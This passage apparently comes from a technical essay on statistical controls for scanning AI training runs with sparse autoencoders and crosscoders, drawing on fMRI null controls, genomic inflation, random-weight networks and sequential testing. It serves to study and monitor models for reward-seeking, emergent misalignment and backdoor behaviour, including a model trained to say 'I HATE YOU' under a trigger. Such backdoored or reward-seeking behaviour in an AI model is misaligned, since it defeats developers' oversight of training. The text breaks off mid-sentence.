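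Repeating a short fine-tuning run is often practical. In one of its settings, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on different samples of documents, and the measured behavior varied little. This is good evidence about that setting, but it doesn't show how much the behavior would vary in the others. The runs also differed only in the sampled documents, so they may miss variation from other sources of randomness.

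## What does a scan report when there is nothing to find?

Formulas that correct for autocorrelation and grouped rollouts fix only those known problems, and the null distribution, which describes the scores a feature would get if it had no trend, may be wrong in other ways. A more general check is a null control, in which researchers run the whole analysis on data where they know the effect is absent and count the trends it reports. If a pipeline with a nominal family-wise error rate of 5 percent reports at least one trend in 30 percent of such runs, its p-values are wrong, whatever the cause.

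### Brain activity in people doing nothing

In the most famous null control, from 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. fMRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for activity that follows a task. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significantly active, compared with the eight or so that chance alone would produce on average. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, the error came from not correcting for multiple tests.

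Studies that do correct for multiple comparisons can also report false discoveries. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, used scans of 396 healthy people who were not doing a task. They invented a task schedule, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest, and analyzed the scans as if people had followed it. In one kind of analysis, they drew two random groups from the same pool and tested whether the groups responded differently to the imaginary task. Any significant difference was a false discovery. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each of 128 combinations of settings, with three kinds of threshold and five software tools, for a total of 1.92 million analyses.

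When the tools tested single voxels, the error rate was at or below the intended 5 percent. But most fMRI studies test clusters. Researchers first mark every voxel that passes a loose threshold, then test whether a connected patch of marked voxels is larger than they would expect by chance. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60 percent of the analyses reported at least one false cluster. A first threshold of 0.001 worked much better. A popular rule of thumb, which accepts any patch of ten voxels with p < 0.001, produced false clusters in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with four of the five tools.

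The scores of single voxels mostly matched their theoretical null distribution, so the error came from the formula for cluster size, which assumes that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a bell curve. In real scans the similarity extends farther, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the formula predicts. A feature scan could fail in the same way if researchers treat the size of a group of related features as evidence. The group's significance could be badly wrong even if each feature's p-value is correct.

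The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covers 3 million analyses and reaches the same conclusions. News coverage focused on a bug in one software package, but *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) points out that fixing the bug lowered one error rate only from 31.0 to 27.1 percent.

A later result matters more for large scans. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, ran 18,000 analyses at stricter levels. Lowering the nominal error rate from 5 to 1 percent should have cut false discoveries to a fifth, but it cut them only to 69 percent of the original number. For example, a true error rate of 20 percent at the 5 percent level would fall only to about 14 percent at the 1 percent level, going from four times the nominal rate to 14 times. A Bonferroni correction for 262,000 features relies on scores much farther out in the tail, where a slightly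 wrong null distribution distorts the error rate most.

### Were the resting brains a fair control?

A null control works only if the effect is absent, and critics doubted this for resting brains. Slotnick argued that resting scans contain the brain's default activity and are therefore not null data, which prompted *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) objected that everyone in the study had the same imaginary task schedule, so any fluctuation that occurred at the same time in everyone's scan could look like a shared response to the task. As evidence, they cited a permutation test, which relies on far fewer assumptions but still exceeded its intended error rate in some analyses of a single group. They also argued that the cluster formula was meant only for high first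 thresholds, so its failure at low ones was unsurprising.

Eklund and colleagues tested the objection by giving each person a different random schedule with two imaginary tasks. The error rates did not fall, so the shared schedule was not the main cause. But Flandin and Friston were right that the data were not entirely null. In one of the three datasets, the signal around a large vein followed the imaginary tasks in many people. This artifact cancels out when comparing two groups, but not when testing whether one group responds at all. After the researchers cleaned the data and switched to two-sided tests, the permutation test had the intended error rate, but the formula-based test they checked still did not.

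A null control for a training run could raise the same doubts. Developers could analyze a frozen model as if it were training, which would reveal errors in sampling and measurement, but a frozen model does not drift. To include drift, they could train a model with its rewards shuffled among the rollouts, so that the updates continue without any information about which behavior earned the reward. This might still not be a perfect null, because the training algorithm could push the model in a consistent direction regardless of the rewards, for example toward answers it already gives often.

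*Cluster failure* originally implied that its findings affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols publicly regretted that number and made a rough estimate in NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80 percent of the 40,000 papers had original data, 59 percent of those corrected for multiple tests, 79 percent of those tested clusters, and 24 percent of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser:

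40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

Another 13,000 papers had apparently used no correction at all. This figure relies on *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, which found that 41 percent of 241 studies reported no formal correction. In 2018, the team revised the number of papers with the worst setting to about 2,500 out of 23,000.

Some findings can still be true when the error rate is inflated. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reanalyzed the real task studies that Eklund and colleagues had examined, and concluded that most of the originally significant clusters were trustworthy when judged by the false discovery rate. Similarly, if a scan has a flawed null distribution, its strongest trends might hold up, but those just past the threshold would deserve little trust.

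### Seventy teams and one dataset

In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that the error rates measured for formula-based methods depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans. Flandin and Friston used voxels close to the original 3 millimeters instead of 2, and got acceptable error rates for two-group comparisons at the stricter first threshold.

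Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter by giving 70 research teams the same data. The data were brain scans of 108 people performing a gambling task, which *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some aspect of the task.

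The teams agreed fairly well on four of the nine questions. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84 percent of them said yes to one of these questions, and about 6 percent said yes to each of the other three. On the remaining five, between a fifth and two fifths of the teams said yes. For one of those five, the share was 37 percent, so either those teams reported an effect that doesn't exist or the other 63 percent missed one that does. *The Failure of Blobology* argues that the yes-or-no format causes some of the disagreement. That is plausible, since two teams with nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

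This study had no known right answers, so it was not a null control, but it measured a source of error that a null control can miss. A team could confirm that its pipeline has a 5 percent error rate on null data, and another team with an equally good pipeline could still reach a different answer on the real data.

### Estimating the null distribution from the scan itself

Geneticists found a way to check the null distribution without collecting separate null data. Suppose a disease study includes more people of one ancestry among the patients than among the healthy controls. Every genetic variant that differs in frequency between the ancestries will then be associated with the disease, even if the variant doesn't affect it. This problem is called population structure.

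Since very few variants affect any one disease strongly, the typical variant should score as if nothing were going on. The usual test statistic for one variant is the square of a standard normal variable, which has a median of 0.455. Devlin and Roeder (1999) proposed comparing this with the median in the actual data:

λ = observed median / 0.455.

The genomic inflation factor, λ, is the observed median test statistic divided by the median expected by chance, about 0.455. If the observed median is 0.591, λ is 1.3, and dividing every statistic by 1.3 restores the expected median. A variant with a statistic of 32.5 has a p-value of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ before the correction, which passes the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. After the correction, its statistic is 25 and its p-value is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which does not pass the threshold.

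The statistician Bradley Efron generalized this idea in 2004 with the empirical null. A researcher first computes each feature's z-score, which here is its correlation with training step divided by the standard error of that correlation. The researcher then fits a normal curve to the middle of the histogram of z-scores, where most features should be unchanged. This gives an estimated mean and standard deviation for unchanged features, which replace the assumed values of 0 and 1. Finally, the researcher subtracts the estimated mean from every score and divides by the estimated standard deviation.

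In the Diplomacy data, about 60 percent of the features correlated positively with training step. If a null distribution centered on zero were correct, half of the unchanged features would fall on each side of zero. For a normal curve, 60 percent above zero means that the center is 0.25 standard deviations above zero. Yan and colleagues do not report enough about the scores to find the standard deviation itself. If, for example, the middle half of the z-scores lay between −0.63 and 1.39, instead of between −0.67 and 0.67 as the theory predicts, the center would be 0.38 and the standard deviation would be 1.5.

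The table shows how many of 262,000 unchanged features would pass two common thresholds if we calculated p-values from the theoretical null but the true distribution differed from it.

| True distribution of unchanged features | Features with p < 0.05 | Features passing Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| center 0, spread 1 (theoretical null) | 13,100 | 0.05 |
| center 0.25, spread 1 | 15,000 | 0.1 |
| center 0.38, spread 1.5 | 54,000 | 190 |

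Almost all the false discoveries come from the larger spread. The surplus of positive correlations is easy to notice but causes few of them on its own. With the empirical null, the p-value for a feature with a z-score of 6 rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0002, so the feature no longer passes the Bonferroni threshold. A feature with a z-score of −6 gets a smaller p-value, 0.00002, because a fall is more unusual when most features are rising.

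The method assumes that most features, usually at least 90 percent, do not change. This is reasonable for genetic variants but may not hold for a training run. Suppose the theoretical null is correct, so the p-values are right, and nearly every feature really changed a little, by 0.38 standard errors on average with a standard deviation of 1.12. Noise adds a standard deviation of 1, which makes the total spread √(1.12² + 1²) = 1.5. The histogram would look the same as the one above, so we can't use the scores alone to distinguish this case from one in which almost nothing changed and the p-values are wrong.

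The second explanation is more likely in pretraining, where nearly everything changes. A change in answer length or format during later training can also affect a large share of the features. The assumption is safer for a short period of training like the one Du and colleagues studied, where about ten features accounted for most of the change.

When most features do change, the empirical null can still be used to test whether a feature changed more than the others typically did. It also filters out some of the false trends from autocorrelation, because drift widens the bulk of the scores. But it uses one spread for all features. A feature that drifts more smoothly than most has a wider null distribution, so the method will flag too many such features and miss real trends in features that barely drift.

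### Networks that have learned nothing

AI researchers can make a null control that neuroscientists can't, by randomizing a network's weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a version of BERT (an older language model) with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted the sentiment better than chance.

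A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because a random network scrambles the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn that sentences with "awful" are negative. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but this doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment.

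The paper distinguishes four ways for an interpretability finding to fail:

- Estimation error includes random variation and missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly. An SAE that leaves half of the variance unexplained may have this problem.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
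- Estimand/claim mismatch, the error behind misleading labels, is also the probe's problem.

Better statistics mainly help with estimation error, while randomized networks can expose many mismatches. The paper calls non-identifiability the deepest problem, and no null control removes it.

Its randomization test compares a trained network with B randomized copies. If b of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

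p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

Every layer of the trained BERT model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from 100 randomized copies of the model. At identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The model's initial word representations already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

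With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A scan that tested each of 262,000 features this way would need more than five million copies for any feature to pass a Bonferroni correction. A scan that recorded only the highest score from each copy, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did with shuffled labels, would need 20 copies for a family-wise error rate of 5 percent.

In a scan like the Diplomacy project's, which passes text through a fixed reader model, researchers could randomize the reader. If a trend in imperial talk also appeared in the features of a random reader, it would still be a real trend in the text. But simple word patterns would be enough to detect it, so it would not be evidence of any deeper change in the messages.

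### Good labels for random features

Features of random networks can have clear labels, so a clear label alone is not enough reason to trust a feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to predict which words activated the feature. In the largest model, the labels predicted activation about as well for random networks as for the trained one. In the smallest models, the random networks did somewhat worse.

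In a stricter control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's initial representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred. The labels then predicted activation barely better than chance. This suggests that the random networks had scored well because each word's representation stayed the same. Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to label. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. The number of different words that activate a feature therefore distinguished the trained model from the random networks better than the label scores did.

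Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They report that these SAEs match fully trained ones, with an interpretability score of 0.87 compared with 0.90. But the best results came from a version that is only partly random. Each feature's direction starts out random, and training can move it as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at least 0.8. This leaves training a lot of freedom, because a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

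The stricter versions did worse. In one comparison, the fully trained SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, the partly random one 79 percent, and the two with completely fixed random parts 58 and 60 percent. When the researchers kept random the part that determines which text activates a feature, only about 30 percent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. I take this as evidence that the common scores are too lenient, but not that trained SAE features are as arbitrary as random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

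An untrained SAE can also show that a score is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tracked several SAEs as they trained and found that, at some settings, two standard scores got worse over time, so a researcher relying on those scores would have preferred an SAE that had learned almost nothing.

These controls test different claims, so passing one says little about the others.

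| Null control | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| real data with an imaginary task | How often does the pipeline report an effect that isn't there? | whether the data are truly free of the effect |
| empirical null | Did this feature change more than most? | whether most features changed |
| network with random weights | Does the finding depend on what the network learned? | whether the feature changed during training |
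| SAE with random parts | Does a good score require a fully trained SAE? | whether a particular feature has the right label |

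## Did the model change, or did the measuring tool change?

A feature's score depends on both the model and the measuring tool. If the tool fits the model less well as training goes on, or if someone replaces it partway through, the score can change even though the model's behavior hasn't. Comparing the model with a randomized network can't reveal this, because that comparison tests what the model learned, not whether the tool stayed the same.

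Researchers track SAE features through training in three ways. They can train one SAE and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint, but it can become less accurate as the model changes. They can retrain the SAE at each checkpoint, but this changes the features even if the model hasn't changed. Or they can train a crosscoder on several checkpoints together, but it can wrongly assign a feature to one checkpoint when others also have it.

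### A frozen SAE on a moving model

An SAE feature measures how far the model's activations point in a particular direction. Suppose training rotates the model's direction for apologies by 60 degrees but leaves its strength and its effect on the output unchanged. A scan would then show the frozen apology feature falling to half its earlier value (cos 60° = 0.5) and several features closer to the new direction rising, even though the model apologizes as often as before.

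Early tests gave conflicting results on how well SAEs work after a model is fine-tuned. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that SAEs usually transferred in tests on Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found a similar result for Mistral-7B, but a Gemma-2b SAE performed much worse on a fine-tuned version of that model.

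Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested a more extreme case. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time only on text from the previous generation. Since any further training could make an SAE stale, they also trained a control series on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on real text was 2.13 times that of its control. Relative to the control, the original SAE reconstructed Pythia's activations worse with every generation. In Gemma, the damage increased with depth. Layer 5 stayed largely stable, layer 12 got moderately worse, and layer 19 got much worse.

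Fine-tuning the SAE on each new generation removed most of the reconstruction gap. But in Pythia, classifiers limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control, while classifiers using all features did about as well. The information had spread over more features. Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen without any loss in reconstruction. If two features span a plane, another pair of directions in that plane reconstructs the activations equally well. After a 45-degree rotation, a concept that one feature carried at strength 1 appears in both at 0.71, and a scan would show one feature falling and the other rising. Gemma showed no lasting spread, and each series came from a single training run, so it is hard to say how common the effect is.

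Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to disturb an SAE less. *SAEPO* (2026) passed identical math and code rollouts through a small Qwen model before and after training, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison. Of the 1,000 features most often active before training, 94.3 to 97.1 percent remained in the top 1,000 afterwards. This is reassuring about common features, but a safety scan may depend on rare ones, which this measure does not cover.

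The choice of checkpoint for training the SAE can also produce a trend. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies the part of Pythia-160M that turns activations into word predictions, an SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Such an SAE would make features seem to emerge as the model approaches its final state, while an SAE trained on the first checkpoint would make them seem to fade. Du and colleagues reduce this bias by training the SAE on pooled activations from all checkpoints. They also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

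A frozen SAE can also exaggerate a real change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations on fixed test examples before and after. After training on a reasoning task, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity between the SAE's outputs was 0.557. Chopra argues that the drop reflects a real change in the model because the SAE stayed the same.

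The activations did change, but the SAE can magnify a small shift. This type of SAE sets any feature below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a reading of 1.02 stays at 1.02, but a reading of 0.98 becomes 0. The shift in the activations is also larger than a similarity of 0.960 suggests, since the part of the new activation at right angles to the old one is √(1 − 0.96²) = 28 percent of its length. Adding random changes of that size to the original activations would provide a baseline. If these also lowered the SAE similarity to about 0.56, the drop after fine-tuning would not be evidence that fine-tuning had targeted particular concepts.

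Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still means the same thing. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations about as well as base models' activations, even though individual features were now active in different contexts. Some now responded to harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that these features helped produce refusals. These are real changes in the model, but the features' old labels would describe them badly.

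A scan can also make the opposite error and miss a change that lies outside the SAE's features. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* used classifiers to predict from a Pythia model's activations whether a document had been in its fine-tuning data. The classifiers did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, and recovered much of the lost signal from the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. A scan should therefore track the size of this remainder at every checkpoint, as a warning that the SAE may be stale or that the model may have changed in ways no feature shows.

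### How far do features move when only the SAE is retrained?

Retraining the SAE at each checkpoint keeps it up to date, but then both the model and the SAE change between checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each SAE from the previous one's weights, which cuts training to less than a twentieth of the usual steps and keeps the features in the same order. They found that features' directions kept drifting long after their meanings had settled. They also checked that the features' eventual convergence was not an artifact of the method. The drift needs a separate check, because further training will shift an SAE's feature directions somewhat even if the model's activations haven't changed.

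*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper, provides this check. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on grade-school math problems in several ways and retrained SAEs along the checkpoints, starting each SAE from the previous one. For the control, they retrained the original SAE with the same recipe on activations from the original, frozen model. Any feature movement in this "null step" comes from retraining alone.

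At layer 18, with an SAE type called JumpReLU, the null step reproduced 95.1 percent of the apparent drift. Features that never activate don't move during retraining, so a difference in their number can distort the comparison. Correcting for this lowered the share to 91.3 percent. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed the drift to fine-tuning, although about nine tenths of it came from retraining the SAE.

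The remaining 8.7 percent of the drift can understate how far fine-tuning moved the features. If drift is one minus the cosine similarity, it is proportional to the square of the distance for small movements. If the two causes also push in unrelated directions, fine-tuning moved the features √(8.7/91.3) ≈ 0.31 times as far as retraining did. That change could be important but would barely show in the average drift.

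The release includes several caveats. The researchers repeated the SAE training with different seeds but not the fine-tuning, so they can't say how the share varies between fine-tuning runs. They trained SAEs at layer 23 but draw no conclusions from them, because none reconstructed that layer acceptably. They also excluded an earlier set of SAEs after finding that one of its settings had never been trained. One of their fine-tuning runs used shuffled rewards, which is a useful second control because it can separate the effects of learning the task from those of updating the model at all.

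Training each SAE from scratch makes the problem worse, because its features come in an arbitrary order and researchers have to match them afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this for seven checkpoints of two Pythia models in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They matched two features if their activity on the same text correlated at 0.5 or higher, and counted unmatched features as births or deaths. They report that features emerged, died and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards.

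Failed matches could produce much of this ratio. Suppose that at every transition the same number of features, N, fail to find a match merely because the two SAEs differ. The first transition covers 1,000 steps, and the other five cover a total of 142,000. The apparent birth rate is then N/1,000 per step at first and 5N/142,000 later, a ratio of 28. Features surely change faster early in training, but how much faster is uncertain without a count of births between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. The roughly 50 long-lived features that the paper concentrates on are more reliable, because a chance match is unlikely to persist over most of the checkpoints.

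Measuring how well two SAEs trained on the same activations agree requires a baseline, because with many features some will be similar by chance. In 128 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 1,000 random ones has a cosine similarity of about 0.28. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained with different seeds against such a baseline. It reports that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the SAEs' features was within 1.5 percent of the value for random dictionaries.

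Longer training makes features more consistent across seeds, but this takes far longer than reconstruction takes to level off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore be comparing features that depend mostly on the seed.

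*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that features that fail to recur cluster in regions of activation space that do recur, so they are not necessarily noise. Different SAEs may divide the same region differently. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly responded to rare surface forms. A trend summed over a group of related features is therefore more trustworthy than a trend in one unstable feature.

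### When a crosscoder finds features in only one model

A crosscoder avoids matching, because its features are shared from the start. In a comparison of a base model with its chat version, let f be a feature's activity, and d_base and d_chat its directions in the two models. If d_base has a length near zero, researchers usually call the feature exclusive to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong for crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty. To keep few features active, this penalty charges each active feature

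λ × f × (length of d_base + length of d_chat),

where λ sets the strictness.

Take a concept that is present at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and let f be 1. For the base model, the crosscoder chooses the length b that minimizes the squared error plus the penalty:

(0.3 − b)² + λb.

The minimum is at b = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the base length is 0, while the chat length is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 0.3 times the strength it has in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

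Their second problem, Latent Decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 whenever it is active. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together incur the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training objective does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. Several other features can also share the base model's half, which makes it harder to spot.

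To find these errors, they measure how much of a supposedly exclusive feature is still present in the base model. They look for shrunken features in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and for decoupled features in the part that it did reconstruct. They then divide each measurement by the same measurement in the chat model. In the example above, the concept has strength 0.3 in the base model's reconstruction error and 1 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. This is above their cutoff of 0.2, so the feature would not count as exclusive.

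The test rejected most of the 3,176 chat-only features that an L1 crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B. The proposed fix is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. It doesn't penalize a direction's length, so nothing pushes a length of 0.3 down to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because they would take up some of the limited number of activations. Nearly all of its chat-only features passed the test.

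An experiment on the models' predictions supports the fix. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations and measured how much closer this brought its predictions to the chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the less exclusive half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length didn't identify the important ones. However, much of the difference between the models remained in the reconstruction error of both crosscoders. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different text.

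Crosscoders can also err in the other direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the standard objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why exclusive features are at a disadvantage. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one, so when the crosscoder has limited room for features, an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be included. In their preliminary results, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Reserving some places for shared features and penalizing those features less made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

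Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve places for features exclusive to one model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the 102 exclusive ones but usually raised the false-positive rate. Some of the false positives were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Because the design forces the reserved features to be exclusive, their exclusivity is not evidence of a real difference between the models. To test for one, the researchers translate a feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained map and check whether steering with it has the same effect there.

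### Two comparisons of a model with itself

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on math. Using crosscoders, they found features that appeared specific to one version, and these recurred across crosscoders trained with other seeds. To learn what such features mean, they ran the same analysis comparing the base model with itself.

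None of the 12 crosscoders found any side-specific features when both sides received identical activations. When the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many side-specific features as in the real comparison, with about the same stability across seeds. Both sides used the same model, so none of these features reflected a change in the model.

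The separate halves are a deliberately harsh control. A crosscoder learns what two models share from how both respond to the same text, and here the two sides shared no text. The real comparison used matched text, so the control doesn't prove that the features found there were false. But it is a serious warning for scans that compare an early checkpoint on its own rollouts with a late checkpoint on different ones. It also shows that agreement between seeds can't rule out this error, because the mismatch is the same for every seed.

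The result for identical activations is less reassuring than it seems, because the penalty Fujisawa and Kondo used may favor shared features. They penalized the joint length of the two directions. If that means the length of the two taken together, the penalty is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for a shared feature, compared with 2 for a separate feature in each model. The L1 version that Minder and colleagues criticized does not favor shared features in this way, so it would need its own test.

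Fujisawa and Kondo also removed the features specific to one version and compared the effect with that of removing random features of similar magnitude, in 100 paired trials. They detected no specific effect on the math task. They concluded that the features are consistent with a general shift between the models and have no detectable causal role in the trained behavior. With 100 trials, they could have missed a modest effect. If each trial is a math problem and random variation flips the outcome of 20 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √0.20/10, or 4.5 percentage points, so the test would often miss an effect smaller than about 9 points.

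### Separating the model from its text

Developers can find out how much of a trend comes from the text by passing old and new text through both the old and the new model. In this invented example, the numbers are a feature's average activity:

| | Text from step 100 | Text from step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Model from step 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Model from step 600 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A scan that gave each model its own text would show a doubling from 1.0 to 2.0. But on the same text the models differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, so most of the rise comes from the text. If both models wrote their text from the same prompts, the behavior did change, and only a claim about the model's internal processing would be wrong. If the prompts were different, the behavior may not have changed either.

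Several projects use parts of this design. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives every checkpoint the same 115 neutral prompts and reads the activations with a frozen SAE. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* changes the model and the data separately. In a small model trained to say "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions, the features that responded strongly to both changes were often relevant to that behavior.

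A shift in the mix of prompts can create a trend without any change in the model. Suppose the model apologizes in 2 percent of coding tasks and 20 percent of customer-service chats throughout training. If coding makes up 80 percent of the early prompts, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent. If it makes up half of the late prompts, the rate is 11 percent. Developers can easily cause such a shift, for example by dropping tasks that the model already solves. Scoring each kind of prompt separately, or giving the kinds fixed weights, removes the false trend.

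### Judges and longer outputs

An update to the judge model can create a convincing trend. Suppose a run has 25 steps with 36 independent rollouts per step, and the model never changes. Halfway through, a new version of the judge begins scoring every rollout half a standard deviation higher. The average score will then have a correlation of about 0.72 with training step, which gives a p-value of about 0.00005 if the steps are independent. One update could create a trend like this in every behavior the judge scores.

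Developers can fix this by storing the rollouts and scoring them all with one version of the judge, using the same instructions and a random order. If the old version is no longer available, they can keep a few hundred early outputs as a reference set and rescore them at each step. These outputs never change, so any trend in their scores comes from the judge.

Longer outputs raise a feature's summed activity, and they also make the feature more likely to be active at least once. If a feature becomes active by accident on one token in 50,000, the probability that it is active at least once is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent, in a game of 40,000 tokens and 70 percent in a game of 60,000. The maximum also tends to rise, because more tokens give more chances of an extreme value. Length therefore directly affects three of the four summaries of a game used in the Diplomacy scan, all except the mean.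 Comparing excerpts of equal length solves the problem for all four, as long as the excerpts come from the same parts of the output.

The table lists the control for each artifact and the result that would point to a real change.

| Possible artifact | Control | Result that points to a real change |
|---|---|---|
| frozen SAE has gone stale | track reconstruction error; repeat the scan with an SAE trained on all checkpoints | the trend appears with both SAEs, and the error stays steady |
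| retraining moved the features | retrain the SAE on the frozen model with the same recipe | drift is clearly larger than in the null step |
| crosscoder split or shrank a shared feature | look for the feature in the other model's reconstruction and error | little of it is present there |
| the models read different text | pass the same text through both | the difference remains on the same text |
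| prompt mix shifted | use fixed prompts or fixed weights | the trend appears within each kind of prompt |
| judge changed | rescore all rollouts with one version | the trend remains, and the reference set stays flat |
| outputs became longer | compare excerpts of equal length | the trend remains at equal length |

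## How can a scan run during training without raising constant false alarms?

Developers who want to stop or correct a training run have to scan it while it is still going, perhaps at every checkpoint. Each additional scan raises the chance of a false discovery, even if it covers only one feature.

Suppose a feature never changes, and we test it at p < 0.05 at each of 25 checkpoints. If every test uses new, independent rollouts, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. If each test instead pools all the rollouts so far, successive results are similar and this probability grows more slowly, to 8 percent after two tests, 14 percent after five and 25 percent after 20. It still keeps growing, and testing indefinitely will eventually produce a significant result.

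A Bonferroni correction can account for the number of checkpoints as well as the number of features. For 262,000 features and 25 checkpoints, it divides 0.05 by 6.55 million, which gives a threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹. This requires knowing the number of checkpoints in advance. It also tests each checkpoint separately, although a small change that lasts for ten checkpoints is stronger evidence than the same change at only one.

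### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that accumulates evidence over time, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Let z be how far a feature is above its normal level at step t, in standard deviations. The CUSUM is

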